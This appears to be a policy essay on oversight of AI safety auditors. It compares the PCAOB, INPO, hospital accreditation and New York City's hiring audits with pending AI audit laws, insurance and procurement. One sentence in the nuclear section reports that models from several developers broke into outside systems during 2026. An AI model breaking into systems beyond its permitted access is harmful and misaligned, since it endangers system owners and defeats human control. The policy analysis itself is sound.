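The PCAOB faced a political threat in 2025 despite its good record. In April, a draft House bill proposed to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, as Bramwell (2025) reported in *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. Republican senators estimated that this would save about $771 million over ten years. The House passed the plan as part of a large budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, then objected to the plan, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB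 Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*, and the Senate dropped it.

The SEC then changed the PCAOB without a new law. It replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4%, and its chair's pay by 52%. In June 2026, the new board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

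Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the 2027 budget is about 12% below that of 2025 and, as of late November, still needed the SEC's approval. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the board promises to spot poor audits faster and to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage.

There is a respectable case for the SEC's control. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, calls it "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the board holds over audit firms, and describes the levy as a tax on public companies. A smaller budget does not necessarily mean worse inspections, and earlier administrations also replaced board members. But audit firms have noticed the change. Kramer quotes a major law firm's advice that there has "never been a better time"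 to challenge inspection findings.

The levy took control of the money away from the inspected firms, which solved the problem that destroyed Bowsher's board, but it left the PCAOB dependent on one agency whose leaders change with the presidency. A law creating an AI inspector could set a minimum budget for several years at a time and require the supervising agency to publish its reasons whenever it cut the budget, removed a board member or changed a finding. Congress could still repeal these protections, so auditors' files and inspection records should go to an archive that would remain if the inspector were abolished.

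### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The nuclear industry funds its own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which keeps its findings secret. This sounds much like the system that failed in accounting. US nuclear operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. The companies' chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting.

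*Hostages of Each Other*, a history by Joseph Rees, describes INPO's hardest case. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors about the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. At Peach Bottom, embarrassment before other executives became powerful only after the regulator had acted.

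Several conditions made nuclear operators take INPO seriously:

- **A shared loss.** An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation after a major accident at any reactor.
- **Little competition.** Most utilities sold power in their own territories, so an engineer from another plant was not a rival.
- **Money.** The industry's insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.
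- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant that ignores INPO's advice.

AI developers only partly meet the first condition. Models from several developers broke into outside systems during 2026, and the public may well blame the whole industry for a worse accident. But customers can switch chatbots in a day, so a developer may profit from a rival's accident. Developers also compete fiercely, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the research that Anthropic redacts from METR's reports. No insurer bases frontier developers' premiums on inspection grades, and no regulator backs an industry inspector as the nuclear regulator does.

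Offshore oil companies are a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a presidential commission recommended an industry safety body modelled partly on INPO. It warned that oil companies competed and guarded their technology, and said the industry's main lobby group should not run the new body, but the lobby group set one up anyway. Developers would probably be tempted to give the same job to the Frontier Model Forum.

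INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage. Because INPO works in secret, it gives the public no assurance. A similar body could help AI developers exchange accounts of accidents and near misses that they would never publish, but its grades would be secret, so a hospital could not use them to choose a model.

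### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set baseline standards, inspect auditors, and accredit them or withdraw accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. Like the PCAOB, it could pay more than the civil service, which would help it compete with developers for staff. The proposal is still an outline, and each part raises a practical problem.

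*Repeat audits.* A separate auditor would redo an audit with access equivalent to the first auditor's. This is a much stronger check than reading working papers, because the second auditor can discover what the first never looked for. PCAOB inspectors cannot do this because they have no direct access to the audited company's management or records. A law or the original contract would have to require the developer to admit the second auditor. The developer would also have to preserve the exact model and settings so that both auditors examine the same system. US accountants must keep their working papers for at least seven years. An AI auditor could keep its prompts, transcripts and scoring rules for as long, and the developer could keep the weights.

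Cost limits how often an inspector can repeat an audit. At AVERI's lower rate per staff-year, repeating a $1 million audit at a leading developer and a three-month, five-person audit at a smaller developer would cost about $1.6 million a year. A public body could afford that, but it would cover only two of twelve developers.

*Agreement between auditors.* Brundage and colleagues want to measure whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. High agreement would show that the criteria are clear, but two auditors with the same training can miss the same problems. When auditors disagree, the inspector should review both auditors' files, because the disagreement alone does not show which of them was careless.

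Accreditation means little if the inspector can't revoke it, but revocation is hard to use in a small market. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large US accounting firms from five to four. In 2005, prosecutors settled with KPMG, which had sold illegal tax shelters, instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another large firm. If five organisations can audit frontier developers, revoking one accreditation removes a fifth of the available auditors. The inspector needs smaller penalties that it is willing to use, such as barring a lead auditor for a year or withdrawing an organisation's accreditation in one specialty.

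Brundage and colleagues want the inspector's board to have significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The PCAOB's limit of two accountants on a board of five is a reasonable model. An AI board could have two members with frontier experience, neither with shares in a developer, and three from fields such as aviation safety, medicine or consumer protection. The three outsiders could outvote the other two, but the inspector would also need to employ its own experts. Otherwise, the board would depend on the auditors to explain their own mistakes.

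The proposal would let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could capture the inspector. This would directly address the PCAOB's recent trouble. But governments often refuse foreign inspectors. China gave the PCAOB full access only in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges, and American officials may be no more willing to let a foreign appointee read files about an unreleased US model. Under a more modest arrangement, each government would recognise the inspector's work separately and could later withdraw that recognition.

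### Private bodies and public power

In the US, the constitution also limits what a nonprofit inspector can do. The leading case, *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), began when the PCAOB criticised a small Nevada accounting firm, which then challenged the board's existence. Both sides accepted that the board, though legally a nonprofit, was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause too. The court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection from removal left the president with too little control over people who exercise executive power.

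The court struck down the board members' protection from removal but let the rest of the PCAOB continue. The SEC has since been able to remove members at will, which makes it easier for each new administration to replace the board. The ruling also creates a difficulty for the international proposal, because officials who exercise US government power must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and a foreign government cannot appoint them.

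Congress might instead keep the inspector private and give it legal powers, in which case another line of cases applies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding rules on wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. A private body may therefore help to regulate if a public agency makes the final decision.

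Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency needs over a private regulator. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress then gave the commission that power, but appeals courts disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules. In June 2025, the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.

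FINRA, the private body that oversees US securities brokers, tried to expel a broker called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it, because expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any public official had considered the case. If a law requires developers to use accredited auditors, revoking an auditor's accreditation would have much the same effect.

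The safest American design would therefore give a federal agency the power to rewrite the inspector's standards and to review serious penalties before they take effect. This would make the inspector slower and more exposed to politics, but courts would be more likely to accept the design. These limits concern power that comes from the state. A nonprofit normally uses no such power when it withdraws its own certificate from an auditor, if no law makes the certificate compulsory. Contract and competition law still apply to the withdrawal.

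### Inspecting without legal power

Some pending bills would create official oversight of auditors, but a nonprofit can start by reviewing the reports that auditors already publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent watchdogs that would check assessments against AEF-1, note whether reports contain enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work, and publish results at least quarterly. Two readers should score each report separately, using the same scoring sheet.

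| Question for the reader | Entry in the log if the answer is missing |
|---|---|
| Who did the assessment, and who paid? | Unknown evaluator or undisclosed funding |
| Which model versions and parts of the company did it cover? | Scope too vague to compare with the product on sale |
| What did the evaluator ask for and not get? | No statement on refused access |
| Could the developer cut or block the report? | No statement on publication rights |
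| Could another auditor with the same access repeat the main steps? | Missing prompts, budgets, scoring rules or samples |

The log should separate information that the auditor never mentioned from information that the developer redacted and information that the developer refused to give the auditor. Only the first is clearly the auditor's fault. After a year, readers could see whether one developer refuses far more than the others. If evaluators publish 40 reports a year and two people spend three days reading each, the work takes about one staff-year, which costs $464,000 at AVERI's lower rate.

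Such reviews measure disclosure better than quality. METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic would score well on most of the sheet, but Anthropic's redactions would still prevent outsiders from reproducing its reasoning. A careless auditor could also learn to fill in every box. The nonprofit should therefore give the last question the most weight and spend part of its budget on repeat audits.

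Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, because a second team can download the same version without anyone's permission. Each year, the nonprofit could pick a few published assessments, some at random and some because their conclusions matter most, and pay another evaluator to repeat the main tests. For closed models, the second team could test the public version, or ask the first auditor for its transcripts and score them again. Before seeing any results, the nonprofit should commit to publishing all of them. Auditors should get two weeks to correct factual errors, and their replies should appear with the review. The nonprofit can report that two teams got different results, but it should not accuse an auditor of negligence on that evidence alone.

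Brundage and colleagues include AI companies among the possible funders of this work. The Public Oversight Board's experience is a good reason to refuse money from both AI companies and auditors. A nonprofit inspector should also decide in advance when it would stop. If auditors stopped answering its questions, or a funder tried to choose which reports it reviewed, it could go on issuing reviews that looked like oversight but weren't. The Public Oversight Board closed to avoid that, and a nonprofit could write into its founding rules that it would close if either problem arose.

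## Getting audits required by law, buyers and insurers

A nonprofit can review published audits only if developers order them, so someone with power over the developers has to ask for audits. Legislatures, government agencies, private customers, insurers and courts can all give force to a voluntary standard, but they need different things from the nonprofit that wrote it.

| Route | How the standard gains force | What a nonprofit contributes | How failure shows |
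|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law requires audits and refers to accepted standards | Text that a regulator can cite; advice to legislators; a public list of who has complied | Companies decide that the law doesn't cover them |
| Government purchasing | An agency buys only audited systems | Contract wording; a way to recognise qualified auditors | Agencies waive the rule when they are in a hurry |
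| Customers' contracts | Hospitals or banks make an audit a condition of sale | A model clause that names the claim, the assurance level and the expiry date | Buyers file certificates without reading them |
| Insurance | An insurer offers cover, or a lower price, after an audit | Incident records; audit reports in a common format | Audited and unaudited companies pay the same price |
| Courts | A judge or jury treats the standard as evidence of reasonable care | A dated public standard with a reason for each requirement | Each side's expert cites a different standard |

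Only a law can require audits of developers that would rather lose a customer than admit an auditor. US charities can lobby for such a law, but only within limits. Under a formula most of them can choose, a charity with AVERI's planned budget of about $6.5 million a year could spend up to $475,000 a year on lobbying, or roughly one staff-year. Technical advice that a legislative committee requests in writing does not count towards the limit, so a nonprofit with a tested standard may achieve more by answering legislators' questions than by campaigning.

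### What the states have passed

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers. It was the first to make them hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The table compares the Act with two California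 laws, a Virginia law and a New York bill.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 | New York A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since July 2026 | Law since September 2026 | Law since September 2026 | Enacted in 2026 | Introduced July 29, 2026 |
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody, but it regulates audits of compliance with state law | Nobody | Large frontier developers |
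| Against what | The developer's own framework and the Act's disclosure rules | Methods that each verifier proposes | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Not yet decided | The developer's own framework, its redactions and its public statements |
| By whom | A competent third party | An independent verification organisation (IVO), if a company wants one | A registered auditor | IVOs, if a later law creates them | A third-party verifier |
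| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency registers auditors | A state agency, if a later law says so | Nobody until 2029, then a state office |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | The criteria for IVOs | Auditors' details, but not their reports | Nothing about audits yet | The verifier's own summary, within 60 days of completion |
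| When duties begin | January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | A licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | 30 days after it becomes law |

Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the audit's result, but it leaves much else open. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no generally accepted standards. If a nonprofit publishes a tested standard during 2027, auditors will probably use it. Otherwise, each auditor will work out its own standard with the client's lawyers.

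The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. A developer with a weak framework can pass more easily than one with a demanding framework, because it has fewer commitments to meet. The state gets only the redacted report, and the audit provision sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

One state's rule lets developers forbid auditors to copy or keep documents, which protects secrets but would leave a later inspector with little to examine. If one audit served both that state and California, the rule would conflict with AB 1405, the California measure that requires auditors to keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years.

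Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage of qualified auditors and advises developers to start looking for one now. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine could therefore be no more than the cost of the cheapest audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels.

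The New York State Assembly (2026) bill would correct several of these weaknesses. The verifier would judge the developer's redactions, compare the developer's public statements with the findings, and publish the summary itself. The attorney general could read the full report. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could stop verifiers' employees from joining a developer for some time after they leave. The bill went to committee in late July, and New York bills lapse at the end of 2026, so its sponsor will probably have to reintroduce it.

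California regulates verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) tells the Government Operations Agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. These groups are the most direct opening in any state for a nonprofit with a draft standard. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the law establishes third-party evaluations, but also calls it voluntary. The state could easily end up with a list of approved verifiers that have no clients.

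The text of AB 1405, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter about conduct. Auditors may not examine their own work or discuss jobs with a client during an audit. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who had a material role in its subject while working for the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped that rule. The state will not test auditors' competence before registering them, and licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules. From 2029 an unregistered person may not conduct a covered audit, which could apply even to evaluators that charge nothing. A nonprofit could ask the agency to clarify in its regulations whether it does.

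Virginia's law only orders a study. A legislative commission will recommend how to license IVOs, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators in Illinois and California.

### The federal bill

In July 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a national version, the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. A June draft already relied on licensed IVOs. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the audit provision and would put a second, more demanding check on the largest companies.

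| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
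| How often | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The same, but the under secretary can review redactions |
| When it begins | One year after the law passes | One year after the government licenses the first IVO that can take on work |

The developer would choose and pay the auditor in both cases. But an IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording. The IVO would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The under secretary could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the repeat audits Brundage and colleagues want. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

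The hardest part would be applying the IVOs' test, which treats risk reduction as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that knows how to test models for weapons risks would also have to estimate the value of future medical research, using evidence that mostly comes from the developer. A developer could pass by promising larger benefits instead of reducing the danger. A nonprofit could help by proposing a separate limit for each kind of risk.

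The start date is a weakness too. If the government never licensed an IVO, the second duty would never begin. Meanwhile, Section 9 would stop states from enforcing their own audit duties against developers, so Illinois might lose its audits years before the stronger federal check began. California's registry might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

The bill was introduced as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Fathom (2026) calls it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification, so a later version seems likely.

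Some developers also want a law requiring outside tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed. In 2024 the company wanted to experiment before deciding what a testing law should require. By June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with power to block or reverse a release.

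### The White House accord and the EU code

On September 29, 2026, the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which large AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response to them.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the minimum qualifications and outside quality review she proposes would favour firms like hers. Her objection is still correct, and it also applies to much of the Illinois law. A nonprofit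 could publish a short definition of a qualified assessor and ask each signatory whether it accepts that definition.

The EU's code of practice, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to testing a model themselves and having qualified independent evaluators test it too. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

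The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. A public list of evaluators, with their specialities and availability, would make it much harder for developers to claim that they could not find a suitable one.

Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. The evaluators report on a model, so the code does not create an audit of the whole company. The public may see only a summary. When the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but can propose its own way of doing so.

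### Whether passing should protect a developer in court

A standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. A negligence case usually depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and both sides use industry standards as evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider a private accreditor's standards in a suit by a patient who had lost a leg after poor care. Courts could similarly treat an AI audit standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if most developers did less.

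Under SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, an audit under standards identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version, in which certification could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour when somebody sued over a certified model. The version before the committee in July 2026 contained no such presumption, but technology trade associations still opposed it.

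Fathom argues for legal protection because verification is voluntary. A developer that invites a strict auditor pays for the work and creates a document that an injured person's lawyer may later use against it, while a developer that avoids auditors has neither problem. Legal protection gives the careful company something in return. It also lets companies know in advance what counts as reasonable care, which courts may otherwise take years to decide.

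Critics reply that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 4%. It saves $60 million in expected damages, so the developer should buy it. If a certificate lets the developer avoid half of those damages, the safeguard saves only $30 million, less than it costs. The certificate then makes the public less safe unless the auditor insists on the safeguard. The certificate also becomes valuable enough that developers have a reason to shop around for a lenient auditor.

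From 1996, Michigan law blocked nearly all injury lawsuits over drugs that the federal regulator had approved. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, but Michigan patients mostly could not recover damages as patients in other states did. Michigan repealed the law in 2023. Drug approval usually requires large clinical trials, which provide much better evidence than any current AI audit, so the case for a full shield from lawsuits is even weaker for AI than it was for drugs.

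A narrower protection could answer much of the criticism if it met these conditions:

- Evidence of carelessness can overturn the presumption.
- It covers only the claim, model version and settings that the auditor examined, and it ends when the audit expires.
- The developer loses it by withholding evidence or ignoring a recommended fix.
- The audit reached at least AAL-2, and somebody other than the developer chose the auditor.
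- The injured person's lawyers can read the full report, if necessary under a confidentiality order.

The safest version would protect developers only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. Injured people would still receive compensation, and developers would still gain something from an honest audit.

The FRONTIER Act limits the liability of IVOs but not of developers. After a catastrophe, an injured person could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A business could not sue the IVO for lost property. IVOs would therefore not be liable for ordinary carelessness, and the main penalty left would be losing their licence. Capping damages instead would still make a careless IVO pay something.

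### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias each year and to post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, women's *impact ratio* is 0.6. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

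Publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, so employers with bad results have a reason to decide the law does not apply to them. The city's rules made this easy because they cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor, and an employer can say its recruiters always decide. That may be why Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers.

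A state comptroller's audit released in December 2025 found that the city's consumer protection agency relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the law. The agency also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

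Frontier audit laws will probably avoid some of these problems. Illinois uses revenue and computing power to decide who is covered, and from 2027 large developers must register with the state, so officials will know whose report is missing. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so a nonprofit could keep a public list of when each developer's report is due and check it in an afternoon. But the city's experience suggests that the nonprofit should also read the reports, because checking only that a report exists will miss most of what is wrong with it.

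### Medicare and the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit founded in 1951, inspects and accredits hospitals for a fee. When Congress created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, it let accredited hospitals qualify for payment without a separate government inspection. Few hospitals can survive without Medicare, so Congress's adoption of this private standard made voluntary accreditation almost essential, although hospitals could choose a state inspection instead.

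The government sometimes sends state inspectors to recheck accredited hospitals. In 2004 the GAO reported on 500 such checks. The inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those (78%). Because the 1965 law had named the Joint Commission, Medicare officials could not withdraw its recognition. Congress removed this special status in 2008, and the Joint Commission has since had to apply for approval like its competitors. An AI law should therefore set criteria for recognising a standard or an accreditor and give the recognition an end date. A nonprofit should ask legislators not to name it in the law.

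*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018) compared outcomes for more than four million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals.

| Outcome | Privately accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
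| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance, and they point in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other private accreditors.

The study suggests that private accreditation produces roughly the same results as state inspection. It does not show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in it was inspected in some way. The hospitals also differed in size and location, and statistical adjustment may not have removed every effect of those differences. For AI, the comparison weakens the argument that private auditors will do better than government ones simply because they are private. Lam and colleagues could count deaths, but a legislature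 that requires AI audits would have to collect its own measure of success from the start, such as how many planted faults the auditors find.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers have begun to separate AI risks from ordinary business cover. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability policies. One clause excludes injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader clause, for policies that protect directors and professionals, that excludes almost any claim connected with a company's use or development of AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and Berkley asked state regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

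Insurers can create demand for audits by excluding AI risks from their policies, because a company that loses its cover has to buy it from another insurer, which will ask about its AI. Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy in 2025 that pays for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. The AI Underwriting Company links cover for AI agents to its own certificate.

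These policies suit a business that uses a chatbot much better than a frontier developer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than a third of the smallest property loss that Illinois counts as catastrophic. The same year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A developer has little reason to accept an insurer's auditor when its possible losses are so much larger than its cover.

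Insurers also need evidence that audits reduce claims before they can offer discounts. If 4% of unaudited products and 2% of audited ones led to a claim each year, an insurer would need records from roughly 1,100 products in each group to detect the difference reliably. It could collect that many records from hospital and customer-service chatbots within a few years, but never from a dozen frontier developers. A nonprofit can help insurers gather the chatbot data by defining what counts as an incident, pooling anonymous claims from several insurers and recording the assurance level of each audit. Insurance probably won't create much demand for audits of frontier developers unless a law requires those developers to buy it.

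### Audits as a condition of sale

Government buyers can move faster than insurers because they don't need years of claims data. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they protected sensitive information, but many weren't protecting it. Under the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began appearing in contracts in November 2025, many contractors will need a certificate from an outside assessor. A nonprofit, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessors.

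In 2020 the Cyber AB offered sponsorships costing up to $500,000 to companies that might want work in the market it was about to control. It withdrew the offer after complaints, and its chairman left. A nonprofit that wants a similar role in AI should refuse such money before a government makes the nonprofit's approval valuable.

Purchasing rules may also outlast audit laws. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep their own rules for buying AI while overriding the audit duties they impose on developers. Illinois or California could still refuse to buy a model that lacked a recent audit. Such a rule would affect only developers that want to sell to the state, and an agency that needed a system urgently might waive it. The nonprofit should ask for a public list of waivers and the reasons for each.

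Private contracts can have a similar effect. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops to follow a common security standard, and the larger shops need a regular outside assessment. No general US law created this system. But a certificate may be weak evidence of security. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

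A single hospital has little power over a frontier developer, but most US hospitals buy through a few large purchasing groups. A nonprofit could offer these groups a model contract clause and help them understand the resulting audit reports. The clause should specify the lowest acceptable assurance level and the claim that matters to the buyer, for instance that the model does not give dangerous advice about drug doses. It should require the developer to disclose within a week any change to a setting the audit depended on. It should also let the hospital stop using the model without penalty if the audit lapses, because otherwise the hospital has no way to enforce the other terms.
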